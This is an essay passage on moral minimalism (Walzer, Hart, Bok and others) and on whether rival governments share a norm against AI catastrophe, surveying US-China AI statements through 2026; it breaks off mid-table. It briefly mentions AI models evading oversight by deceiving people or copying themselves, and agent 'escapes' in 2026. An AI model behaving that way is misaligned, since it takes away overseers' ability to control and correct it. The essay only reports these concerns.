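Nussbaum herself identifies the weak point, which is the step from a shared question to a single answer. People who hear thunder experience the thing they want to explain, but people who face death or scarcity experience only the circumstances that call for virtue, and different responses might be equally good. Walzer's hundred architects all have to design a school, but it does not follow that only one design is correct. Nussbaum replies that debate may leave a small number of acceptable answers rather than one, and that ruling out the bad ones would still be an achievement. This brings her close to Walzer, whose minimum also rules some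 things out and leaves the rest open.

Another objection is that even the experiences are not really shared. The Stoics argued that infants learn to think of pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. Nussbaum finds this highly implausible, but she grants that culture shapes experience and that there are no "uninterpreted" facts beneath it. She falls back on eight features of human life that she thinks overlap heavily across cultures: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, cognitive capability, practical reason, early infancy, affiliation and humour. She relies most on the body. People of different origins need much the same nourishment, whatever their customs about food. A critic who starts from the body can also object on behalf of people so persistently deprived that they have stopped wanting what they lack. Walzer's test of adequacy needs such a critic because it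 depends on someone complaining.

Marx's more radical objection is that some of the experiences behind the virtues could disappear. Generosity with one's own property presupposes private property, which a society could abolish. Nussbaum leaves the question open for generosity but doubts that courage or justice would become unnecessary. The same worry applies to Walzer, since a rule that recurs because the occasion for it recurs may lose its point if the occasion disappears.

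Shared occasions therefore explain why moralities resemble one another, but they justify a rule only with the added premise that some responses serve human life better than others. Walzer holds a modest version of that premise, because he thinks some responses fail their occasions. He and Nussbaum differ mainly over the responses that do not fail. Nussbaum expects cross-cultural debate to keep improving them, because people usually seek what is good, not merely what their ancestors did. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tests this by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with a contemporary one. Walzer also thinks peoples can learn from each other, but he does not expect them to converge and would not count convergence as progress.

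### Persons, societies and weak foundations

In his chapter of Haddock and colleagues' book, Peri Roberts presents Walzer with a dilemma. If different moralities overlap, the overlap is either a happy accident or exists for a good reason. An accidental overlap could end, and it gives no reason to anyone whose morality lies outside it. If there is a good reason, Walzer ought to say what it is.

Roberts looks for the reason in what people must assume when they justify themselves to one another. A justification has to suit its audience. Someone can count on love when asking a favour of a sister, but not when asking a stranger. But audiences change, and Roberts sees no boundary that reasons can never cross. He borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that people cannot know how far the effects of their actions reach, and that even someone who posts a letter depends on many strangers. On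 some questions the audience may be everyone, and reasons meant for everyone can assume only the barest ideas of what a person and a society are.

Rawls and O'Neill each supply such ideas. For Rawls, a society is a fair system of cooperation, and a person is someone who can take part in it, act on principles and pursue some idea of a good life. O'Neill assumes less than Rawls, requiring only a number of agents who may affect one another, have no built-in harmony and can follow some form of social life. Roberts admits that a convincing account will be difficult to give and that any account will be provisional. But he thinks that without one, every justification of justice will hold only in its own context.

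Haddock starts from the experience of not knowing what to do. People who need each other's cooperation cannot treat every choice as arbitrary. They may toss a coin to decide who serves first at tennis, but nobody could make sense of a person who decided everything that way. Anyone who thinks hard about a choice assumes that some answers are better than others, and Haddock calls such assumptions weak foundations. They are weak because they fit many ways of life and don't entail any particular institutions, but he says they can "filter out nonsense".

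Walzer could fairly reply to Roberts that he already has a conception of the person. He describes moral agents as creative, attached to others and exposed to power, and this explains why similar rules recur. He could also make his complaint about moral Esperanto against Haddock, who concedes that his own foundations are not neutral and that liberal theory currently provides resources for understanding them that other traditions lack. These assumptions are also far from a rule, because two people can agree that they must reason together and that cooperation is possible without yet agreeing on a single prohibition. O'Neill believes that substantive principles follow from her premises, but Roberts's chapter only makes room for such a derivation and does not carry it out.

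Gregory defends Walzer by arguing that his critics face the same problem. He says every moral theory rests either on a premise that its author takes as given or on the conventions of some society, so some circularity is unavoidable. That may be true, but Walzer still has to answer Roberts's question. His best answer is that the overlap exists because vulnerable people everywhere have to live with power, and that their claims count. This is a weak foundation in Haddock's sense, but not a foundation in the strict sense, because neither Walzer nor these critics show how to derive a definite set of rules from it without drawing on some tradition.

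### Hampshire's line between justice and custom

If morality is partly universal and partly local, it would help to know which parts are which. In 1983, Stuart Hampshire assigned justice to reason and family life to custom. He thought societies ought to converge on principles of justice but have a "license for distinctiveness" in sex, family and friendship.

Walzer objects that much distribution takes place within families. In most of the societies that anthropologists study, kinship rules determine who lives with whom, who has power over whom, who gives a dowry and who inherits. If a daughter gets no land because custom gives it all to her brothers, her complaint is about both her family and justice, so Hampshire's scheme would put her case on both sides of the line.

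Hampshire treats justice as a limit on custom. Societies may arrange family life as they like, provided their rules do not cause "evident and avoidable unhappiness" or offend accepted principles of fairness. He compares customs to languages, whose grammars differ even though they are thought to share a deep structure. Walzer replies that a deep structure makes a language what it is and is not a standard for correcting it. Linguists who found a language without that structure would stop calling the structure universal and would not correct the speakers, whereas Hampshire would want to correct a morality that lacked fairness.

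Walzer is right about the analogy and about the impossibility of separating family life from justice. But his objection does not refute the idea that justice limits custom, since he accepts that a shared code may limit social practice if it does so across all of moral life. The subordination of women is a good reason to want such limits within the family, because much of it comes from customs of marriage and inheritance.

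Hampshire later revised his position in *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), arguing that people will always disagree about what is just, but that most cultures value fairness in settling disputes, above all hearing the other side. He also recognised a few "perennial evils", such as massacre and starvation, which people feel to be evil without needing a theory. This is close to Walzer's mostly negative minimum. John Horton, discussing Hampshire in Haddock and colleagues' book, points out that a procedure cannot determine who is entitled to use it. Somebody must first settle whether future generations count as a party, for instance. He adds that people may refuse on principle to hear the case for racism, so even the duty to listen depends on their other values.

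### Habermas and the rules of discussion

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, expects more of procedure than Hampshire does. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion among equals. Law & Liberty reports that Walzer thinks the rules of such a discussion already contain much of the substance of liberal or social democratic equality. Participants have to acknowledge one another as equals, claim rights of free speech and practise tolerance. Someone who believes that clerics or elders should decide such matters would have to give up that belief to join the discussion, so the rules would have settled part of the argument before it began.

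A defender of Habermas could reply that this equality comes from argument itself, not from Western politics. Anyone who tries to persuade another person instead of threatening them treats that person as able to judge reasons. But this supports only a small part of what Habermas wants. Elders can offer each other good reasons and never consult the young people whose lives they are arranging. Walzer's objection therefore succeeds against the full set of rules, but it has less force against a bare duty to hear the other side. A government could observe that duty towards a foreign delegation while jailing its critics at home.

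### What the difference means for an agreement between states

None of these theorists was writing about AI treaties, but we can infer that their dispute affects what such a treaty could rely on. Suppose two rival governments agree to prevent some catastrophe.

If a foundation supports their rule, the rule binds governments that never signed and signatories that withdraw. The parties can reason from the foundation to cases that nobody foresaw when they drafted the text. In a dispute, one of them could show that the other had misread the rule, or an arbitrator could show that both had. Only a strong foundation would do all this. Haddock's weak kind could rule out an absurd reading, such as one that allowed a government to cause the catastrophe it had promised to prevent, but it could not settle how many inspectors the parties must admit.

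An overlap gives the parties less, though it may be easier to reach. Each government can accept the rule for its own reasons, one perhaps citing religious duty and the other human rights, and the text need not mention either. But the parties then share little beyond the text that could fill its gaps, so they have to write definitions, thresholds and dispute procedures into it. The overlap may also shrink when a government or its outlook changes, so drafters would have to base the obligation on the promise itself, and not only on the beliefs that led each side to make it. A party that accused the other of a breach would do best to argue from the other's own stated principles. The parties could still act to protect their people against a government that had never accepted the rule, but they could not accuse it of betraying its own standards.

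In some disputes the distinction would make no difference. Horton observes that rulers commit many of the worst atrocities because they expect to gain or fear that an enemy will strike first, not because of moral disagreement. Two governments could hold the same rule, on the firmest of foundations, and each could still break it because it expected the other to do so. They would need a way to check on each other, whatever the source of the rule.

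## Whether human survival is one of the recurring rules

Walzer's suggested list of minimal prohibitions includes murder, torture and tyranny but not the destruction of humanity. The prohibition on murder may already cover it, since destroying humanity would normally require killing a great many people. But a separate rule against it may also be too new to have recurred, because until the twentieth century nobody could do it and societies had little reason to forbid it.

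### Survival as an assumed aim

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart tried to save part of the doctrine of natural law, which holds that human reason can discover rules to which man-made law must conform. Classical versions rested on the belief that everything in nature tends towards a proper end, as an acorn tends to become an oak. Aristotle thought that the human end included cultivating the intellect, and Aquinas that it included knowing God. Hart followed Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, who settled for the more modest end of survival. He assumed only that most people want to go on living most of the time.

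Hart granted that people might not have wished to live. But he thought survival had a special place among human aims, partly because many other ideas depend on it. People who did not generally wish to live would have little use for words like "danger", "harm" or "cure". He also thought that anyone who asks how people should live together has already assumed that they want to live. He wrote that his concern was with "social arrangements for continued existence, not with those of a suicide club".

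Given that aim, he argued, five obvious facts about human life give people reasons to have certain rules:

| Fact | What it gives people reason to have | What would weaken the reason |
|---|---|---|
| People can injure and kill one another | Limits on violence | Bodies that nobody could attack |
| No one is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long | Mutual forbearance and compromise | A few people with immensely greater strength |
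| People are neither angels nor devils | Forbearance, which is both necessary and possible | Angels would not need it, and devils would not keep to it |
| Food, clothes and shelter are scarce | Some form of property, and rules for exchange and promises | Limitless supplies that need no work |
| Not everyone sees their long-term interest or has the will to follow it | Organised sanctions against those who cheat | Reliable foresight and self-control in everyone |

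Hart distinguished these reasons from causes. Psychologists might discover that no moral code can take hold where adults neglect young children, but being fed well in infancy is not people's reason for adopting a moral code. People who know that others can kill them do have a reason to want a rule against killing.

Survival is a premise of Hart's argument, and none of the rules it yields requires anyone to keep humanity in existence. The rules protect persons, property and promises. A viable society must offer these protections to some of its members, but "it need not, unfortunately, offer them to all". Hart's examples are slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. He also recalls a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck says that a steamboat explosion hurt nobody, although it killed a black man, and Aunt Sally calls this lucky because sometimes people do get hurt. If a society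 can last while leaving part of its own population unprotected, it can also last while ignoring the deaths of foreigners. Hart's argument therefore supports rules for the survival of a society's protected members, and extending those rules to the species would require further premises.

Hart's point about approximate equality bears on AI, although he was writing about people. Mutual forbearance makes sense between parties who can hurt one another and need one another's cooperation. Hart thought that if some men were vastly more powerful than the rest, the weak would have to submit "on the best terms they could make". Loss of control over a very capable AI system could put people in that position, since the system would not need to sleep and might not need their help. So a government that accepted Hart's reasoning would have reason to prevent such a system from arising, even if its moral tradition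 had never considered machines.

Hart saw a similar difficulty between states. He thought their unequal strength had for centuries made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open whether atomic weapons, once every state could get them, would make states more equal and their law more like domestic criminal law.

Walzer does not dispute the facts behind Hart's minimum. He replies, as he does to any written code, that no single statement of the minimum can be correct. He adds that a statement will probably take on further meanings from the language it is written in.

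The word "survival" already has such meanings. In a verse from Deuteronomy that Walzer quotes, Moses tells the Israelites to choose life so "that both thou and thy seed may live". That life was one of obedience to God's laws, and the seed were their own descendants. A liberal lawyer writing a rule about survival would probably begin with each person's right to life, and a demographer might begin with the birth rate. Hart could accept much of this, since he left the form of his rules open too. He says, for instance, that scarcity makes some kind of property indispensable, but that it need not belong to individuals. Walzer's reply does not refute Hart's reasons for having rules, but it means two governments could accept those reasons and still disagree about what "survival" covers.

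In *Common values* (1995), the American philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people can share a minimal set of values across national and religious boundaries without giving up their diversity. She holds that even the most primitive communities had to work out these values to survive and thrive. Ethics Sage's *The Search for a Common Set of Moral Values* summarises them as duties of care and reciprocity, limits on violence and deceit, and standards of justice for resolving conflicts. Bok regards them as the minimal form of richer ideals such as love and truth, and as a starting point for dialogue and negotiation.

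Bok's minimum includes positive duties, whereas Walzer expects mostly prohibitions. The difference matters for the survival norm because keeping AI from destroying humanity may require governments to take action, such as inspecting laboratories, as well as to refrain from some actions. But in Bok's account, as in Hart's, survival explains why communities have the values they do and is not itself on the list. She is also referring to the survival of the group.

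### What the ethnographic studies tested

Whether particular rules recur in most societies is partly a question of fact, and anthropologists have tried to answer it. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, begin with the mathematics of non-zero-sum games, which are interactions where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that keep arising in human life. Game theory and evolutionary biology suggest to them seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that people should regard as good wherever they occur:

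- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting prior possession

A single culture that treated one of these behaviours as bad in itself would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues allow that a behaviour may be seen as bad when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank.

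The researchers tested the prediction on anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies. According to ZME Science, the material came to more than 600,000 words from over 600 sources. They coded the accounts by hand for each of the seven behaviours and for whether people thought it good or bad. The judgements were uniformly positive. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally frequent in every region of the world.

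Curry put the result more strongly in remarks published by the World Economic Forum (2019), saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The study supports a more modest claim, since it did not find all seven values in all 60 societies. A gap in the record might mean that a society lacked the rule, or only that the anthropologist never wrote about it. The paper's phrase for the seven, "plausible candidates for universal moral rules", is more accurate.

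Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, repeated the exercise on 256 societies, using software instead of human coders. They found that the software's results agreed with the earlier hand coding well enough to validate the new method. Again, most of the seven values appeared in most societies and in all cultural regions, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. The study provides no evidence about other values, because the software searched only for those seven.

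Neither study tests for a rule about the survival of persons, a people or the species, and neither has a category for the ban on killing. Curry and colleagues considered "care", which a rival theory counts as a basic moral domain, but left it out because they thought it too general to correspond to any one type of cooperation. They did include bravery, which often requires people to risk their lives, and their theory predicts that cowardice, which may save a life, will count as a vice.

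*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a broader doubt about this kind of research. Researchers who bring a fixed theory to traditional societies may miss some of those societies' moral concerns, so the paper proposes deriving the categories from texts, in this case lists of acts that bring divine punishment. Such a search might find a rule about the end of humanity, which a study of seven forms of cooperation would miss.

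The older surveys that Curry and colleagues review offer some indirect evidence. Loyalty was at least moderate towards the local community in 77 of the 83 cultures with data, towards the wider society in 60 of 84, and within ethnic groups in 45 of 86. The scales differ, so the exact proportions deserve limited weight, but strong loyalty was more common towards the local community than towards the wider society. None of these figures measures loyalty to humanity as a whole.

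The same surveys cast doubt on the idea that killing is forbidden everywhere. Revenge was a duty in 48 of 80 cultures. Of 168 societies, 90 considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 considered it a moral imperative. Vengeance does not always mean killing, but a feuding family that killed its enemy's brother could believe it had done right while still condemning murder. The ban on murder recurs partly because "murder" already means wrongful killing, and societies have disagreed a great deal about which killings are wrongful.

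All this gives some support to Walzer's picture of similar rules arising from similar occasions. Curry speaks of people everywhere facing "a similar set of social problems". But he is describing causes in Hart's sense. Natural selection could explain why people admire loyalty without giving anyone a reason to be loyal. It could also have left people with no feelings about a danger their ancestors never met.

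### Persons, peoples and the species

An event or policy can threaten the survival of persons, of a people or of the species without threatening all three. A disease that left everyone healthy but sterile would kill nobody, and nations would continue for decades, but humanity would end with its last generation. A government can end a people by forced assimilation without killing any of its members. A nuclear war could kill most persons now alive and leave enough survivors for the species to recover.

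Rules that protect people are the strongest candidates for recurring rules. Hart derives one from human vulnerability, Bok includes limits on violence, and Walzer lists a prohibition on murder, even if the exceptions vary.

Peoples also make rules for their own survival, but they rarely treat it as an unconditional good. In the passage from Jeremiah that Walzer discusses, God threatens to pull down and destroy any nation that does evil, and relents if it reforms. Martin Buber, whom Walzer quotes, argued that every nation needs some belief or value to inspire its common life, and wrote that a nation with no aim except to preserve and assert itself "deserves to pass away". A people may also have a strong rule about its own survival and none about anybody else's, which is one reason people have so often justified war by appealing to national survival.

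In *Universal Values in the Light of System Science*, the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport argues that survival is a universal value at the level of the species. Like Walzer, he thinks it is easier to find agreement about what is bad than about what is good, and he quotes Rabbi Hillel's negative version of the Golden Rule: "What is hateful to thee do not do unto thy neighbour." Rapoport considers extinction an obvious "bad" for any species, because a species would not exist if enough of its members lacked ways of avoiding death at least until they reproduced.

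The conclusion does not follow if "value" means something that people hold. Rabbits run from foxes, which keeps the species alive, but no rabbit is trying to preserve rabbits. The evolutionary theory that Curry and colleagues use weakens the inference further, because it holds that selection favours genes that help copies of themselves, above all in close relatives. Such selection would produce creatures that protect their young and allies and give no thought to the species. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, so whatever protections their members had did not ensure the species' survival.

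Moral concern also appears to weaken with distance. Earlier research found that people in several Western countries and several small-scale societies judged a wrong less severely when it happened far away or long ago, or when someone in authority had approved it. Researchers call this moral parochialism. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports roughly the same degree of it in Seoul and Los Angeles, although Koreans were more likely to blame the situation, while Americans were more likely to blame the wrongdoer's character.

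These studies asked about wrongs to particular people, and someone unmoved by a distant assault might still be appalled by the death of everyone, including themselves. But most of the people killed would be strangers to them, and the people never born would be more remote still. If the pattern in these studies extends to extinction, people will more easily see an AI catastrophe as a threat to their own families than as a wrong to the species. They may also be slower to condemn a dangerous project that their own government has approved.

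### Whether a rule about the species could have recurred

Walzer's remark that humanity has members but no memory poses a problem for a rule about the survival of the species, although he was not discussing extinction. Onlookers recognised the tyranny in Prague from memory or from stories, but nobody has lived through human extinction, and nobody would be left to describe it. If rules recur because peoples keep having the same experience, this rule lacks the experience that would make it recur.

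The objection is strong against an ancient rule about the species, but a moral occasion need not be a completed disaster. Walzer counts vulnerability and fear among the occasions, and people can fear what has never happened. Since 1945 many societies have lived with the possibility of nuclear war, and each could respond to it in its own religious or political language. That is a short history for a moral rule, and the responses were not independent, because much of the fear spread through the same news reports, books and films. Walzer's theory permits borrowing, however, so a rule about the species may be in the process of recurring.

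Some much older texts also show that people could condemn the destruction of everyone long before anyone could bring it about. Walzer quotes a page of the Talmud on which the rabbis marvel that God made every human being from one mould and yet no two alike. The same page teaches that whoever destroys a single life is like someone who destroys a whole world. In the Qur'an, God tells the Children of Israel that whoever kills a person, except as punishment for murder or corruption in the land, is as if he had killed all mankind. Both texts use the death of everyone to show how bad it is to kill one person, which makes sense only if their readers already thought the death of everyone was terrible. However, some manuscripts of the Jewish text limit the teaching to Jewish lives.

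A rule about descendants could cover cases that a rule about killing does not. Moses spoke of "thy seed", and the Confucian thinker Mencius held that having no posterity was the worst way to fail one's parents. Neither was thinking of the species, but if every family wants its own line to continue, a plague that made everyone sterile would deny this to all of them without killing anyone. Each family could then object to human extinction on its own account, without needing a theory of humanity's value.

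AI raises a further difficulty because people can build a dangerous system without intending to kill anyone, and a ban on murder barely covers accidents. An older kind of rule, about dangerous oxen, fits better. It appears in two ancient Mesopotamian codes, the Laws of Eshnunna and the Code of Hammurabi, and in the book of Exodus. In all three, an owner who has been warned that his ox is dangerous and does not restrain it is liable if it kills a man. The Mesopotamian codes require a payment in silver, whereas Exodus prescribes death for the owner unless he pays a ransom. The rules are similar but not identical, and may have been borrowed from one another. They all concern something that acts by itself but that a person could have controlled.

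The ox rules cannot simply carry over to AI, because they settle what an owner owes to a victim's family, and after an extinction there would be no family and no court. The duty to restrain a thing after a warning does carry over. Together with the ban on killing and the wish for descendants, it gives people in many traditions familiar reasons to accept the survival norm. So the norm looks more like a new application of several recurring rules than an old recurring rule. Walzer does not say this, but it can be inferred from his theory, and it would explain why a person can accept the norm on first hearing it.

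### Honour, faith and freedom

Many traditions rank something above survival. Hart says that Aristotle and Aquinas saw survival as merely the lowest layer of the human good. New Hampshire's state motto, "Live Free or Die", places freedom above life. Soldiers have died for honour, and several religions revere martyrs who could have lived by renouncing their faith. Buddhists seek release from the cycle of rebirth, so they do not treat continued existence as the highest good, although their first precept forbids killing.

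These examples mostly concern people who give up their own lives. A martyr expects others to keep the faith, and a soldier who dies for his country expects the country to go on. The sacrifice has a point because someone survives to benefit from it or remember it. A person can therefore believe that some things are worth dying for and also that nobody may end everyone's life. A tradition that honours the dead has a particular reason to want some people to survive.

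The harder cases are those in which people risk other lives along with their own. Some Americans said during the Cold War that it was better to be dead than red. As a statement about the speaker's own life, that is similar to New Hampshire's motto, but as a reason for risking nuclear war, it would have imposed the speaker's choice on millions of people who had not made it, including communists. A government could reason in the same way about AI and accept some risk to humanity rather than let a hostile power take the lead. It could do this without thinking extinction acceptable, as long as it thought the alternative was bad enough to justify the risk.

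Believers who expect God to end the world present a different problem, since they may welcome what others fear. But most of them do not think humans are permitted to bring about that end themselves. The few who do are exceptions to the norm, which Walzer's "almost universal" allows for.

The collection edited by Ames and colleagues might be a natural place to look for a planetary rule in non-Western traditions. It includes chapters by May Sim on Confucian and Daoist minimal morality, by Oliver Leaman on ritual and geopolitics in Judaism, and by Sun Xiangchen on *qinqin*, or family feeling. It starts from the philosopher Zhao Tingyang's argument that people should look at international relations from the perspective of the whole planet. According to the publisher, the system of sovereign states has become a zero-sum game, and the contributors want to formulate a morality that could help replace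 it.

A project to formulate such a morality is weak evidence that the traditions already contain one. It also aims at much more than the survival norm, since citizens of rival states could keep AI from destroying humanity while feeling little solidarity with one another. Its choice of family feeling as a topic is still suggestive, because a tradition that builds outward from the family may arrive at concern for humanity by a different route from one that starts with individual rights. The strength of that concern may also vary with distance from home.

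### Whether the norm only looks thin

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, challenge the idea that people who agree to prevent an AI catastrophe thereby share something thin. Their argument is part of a larger theory of how people know what behaviour is appropriate in a given setting, presented in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be wrong from a customer-service assistant. They describe such standards of appropriateness as "thick" in Walzer's sense, because they depend on culture and role and are often arbitrary.

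Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who want different things. They reject the view that members of a society share the same deep objective and that all their disagreements are misunderstandings. They are therefore suspicious of attempts to align AI with human values, since one group might impose its own values on the rest.

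The same researchers extend this suspicion to extinction. They argue that preventing AI from killing everyone looks like a thin aim but isn't one, because it ranks one use of resources above others. Money and skilled people that go into containing AI cannot also go into clinics, and delaying a model's release postpones whatever good it would have done. A government whose citizens are dying of treatable diseases might weigh these things differently from a rich one, and on this argument anyone who tells it to put AI safety first is asking it to adopt somebody else's priorities.

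Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *Societal and technological progress*. They question what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the assumption of convergence, persistent disagreement is the normal condition of human life rather than a mistake that better reasoning would remove.

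The paper also argues that children learn thin principles and thick customs together, and that adults punish breaches of both in the same way. People inside a culture therefore cannot reliably tell which of its rules other cultures would accept, or which are essential to cooperation and which are merely "silly". If that is right, the fact that the survival norm seems obvious to an engineer in California is not evidence that it is thin.

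Walzer could agree with that, since he holds that people learn the minimum from encounters with others and not by inspecting their own convictions. Leibo and colleagues limit their claim to what someone can tell using only their culture's vocabulary, which leaves open what people can learn by comparing cultures. The ethnographers attempt such comparisons, and the Mesopotamian and biblical ox laws permit a small one. Neither method yields certainty, but both can show that a rule has appeared in a culture other than one's own.

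The argument about resources confuses an aim with its priority. Suppose the families in a village by a river all want to prevent flooding, but some want to spend this year's money on a higher bank and others on a school. Their disagreement about the budget does not show that any of them is indifferent to a flood. They would all help with sandbags if the river rose. In the same way, two governments can share the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe and disagree about how likely one is, how much to spend on preventing it, and which other goods to give up.

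The same thing happens to Walzer's marchers when they move from "justice" to policy, because every policy requires giving something up, and people judge that loss by what else they value. If a norm became thick whenever upholding it used resources that could go elsewhere, the ban on murder would be thick too, since a city could spend its police and court budget on hospitals.

Hart's argument about the suicide club also applies to Leibo and colleagues, who organise both papers around the question "How can we live together?" and present it as an alternative to asking which values everyone shares. Hart pointed out that any question about how people should live together assumes that they generally aim to live. The 2025 paper likewise treats stable coexistence as a precondition for flourishing, and Leibo and colleagues want to protect the social stability that careful development of advanced AI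 requires. They can reasonably say that this is a practical starting point and not a discovery about human values. Even so, anyone who asks their question has a reason to rule out an answer that leaves nobody alive.

The objection from Leibo and colleagues is stronger against some versions of the norm than others. Hart noted that the common requirements of law and morality are mostly forbearances, which people can satisfy by not doing something, and only partly active services. "Do not release a system that you expect to kill everyone" is a forbearance. Obeying it might mean giving up a profitable or useful system, but few people in any tradition would think the profit a good enough reason to release it. "Spend a tenth of your research budget on keeping AI under control" is a service, and to justify the figure a government would have to compare that spending with everything else the money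 could buy. The survival norm includes the forbearance and also suggests some services, and Leibo and colleagues are right that the services involve thick judgements about priority.

They could also argue that an aim someone never puts ahead of anything else is hard to distinguish from a wish. If a government said that it opposed an AI catastrophe but would not accept a week's delay, a small expense or a minor loss of secrecy to make one less likely, other governments would have good reason to doubt that it held the norm at all. Sharing the norm must therefore include a willingness to give something up for it. Governments that share it can still disagree about how much to give up, just as people who agree that parents must care for their children can disagree about how much a good parent sacrifices.

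Part of the disagreement about priority is factual rather than moral. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues thought that researchers had formed the idea of alignment when they expected advanced AI to be more alien than it turned out to be. A language model can already classify a sweet wrapper as rubbish and a mobile phone as probably someone's property, and they described its typical failures as forgetting which part it was supposed to play. The escapes by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are hard to describe as mere lapses of etiquette. Someone who learns of them may give preventing catastrophe a higher priority without changing any of their values. The 2025 paper also says that its approach does not diminish concerns about AI systems that seek power, though it groups them with concerns about humans concentrating power.

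Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm raises a more serious doubt about whether states have such a norm yet. They define a norm by its sanctions: a behaviour is normative when people who may be strangers to one another have a settled convention of approving it or disapproving of its opposite, and keep up that convention because of precedent. The ban on murder easily meets this definition, but a ban on destroying humanity cannot have precedents of its own, since the first breach would leave nobody to disapprove. States could only build a pattern of sanctions around conduct that risks a catastrophe, such as running a dangerous system after a warning, and they would have to do so while still disagreeing about how large the risk was.

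## What rival governments have jointly said about AI risk

If governments hold a norm against AI catastrophe, their joint statements are an obvious place to look for it. Signing a statement is weak evidence that a government believes it, but others can quote the statement later, as Walzer's scribes could quote the pharaohs' promises.

How strongly a statement shows that two governments agree depends on its form. When both endorse one text, they have accepted the same words. After a meeting, each government often publishes its own summary, called a readout, and an outsider can be sure of agreement only where the two readouts match. An official's remark in an interview shows only what that official's government wants people to think the other side accepted. The United States and China have made all three kinds of statement about AI but have not concluded a treaty on it.

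### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The United States and China both signed, as did Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia did not take part.

The signatories wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They saw substantial risks in intentional misuse and in "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. So the declaration covers misuse and loss of control, but not a war that automated decisions start or widen.

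The promises were much weaker than the warning. Governments agreed to identify risks of shared concern, study them together and develop their own policies, while recognising that "approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but did not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. They also left "catastrophic" undefined, so one signatory could have meant a crippled power grid and another the end of humanity.

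In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. The Bletchley Declaration, issued later that year, is less explicit and does not use the word "extinction". This does not prove that any government rejected the idea, since diplomats drafting for 28 countries look for words that all of them will accept.

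At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a more detailed statement. They described severe risks from models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The United States was among the signatories. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign, so it has not endorsed the fuller description of loss of control.

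### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government reported the same in its summary. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was the new element.

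The two leaders did not sign a joint document, but the matching readouts are good evidence that they agreed. The statement is more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration because it calls for human control of one named decision. It does not explain what control requires. An AI system could still filter the radar data, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a reply. A president with a few minutes to accept or reject it would formally be in control, but might have no independent way to check the recommendation. The leaders also left out conventional weapons and any means of verification, and Russia was not a party.

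### Later summits and who signed

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The signatories called for AI to be safe and trustworthy but did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm.

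A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures.

Governments have also held summits on military AI. The United States and China endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending supported a statement affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not.

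The two governments have signed together mainly when the text was general or committed them to little. They may have had different reasons for refusing other texts, and a refusal is poor evidence that a government rejects the norm behind a text. Britain, for example, objected to the Paris statement partly because it thought the statement did too little on security.

### Texts at the United Nations

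In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote, and both left out military uses, the most divisive subject.

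In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, again without a vote. A text passes this way as long as no country insists on a vote, so its adoption doesn't show that every country actively supported it. The following month the American representative told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

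China has also started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that it began in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI, and warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries the technology.

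### Trump and Xi in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) credited the May visit with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The two later meetings led to more specific claims, and the two governments describe those meetings differently.

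| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
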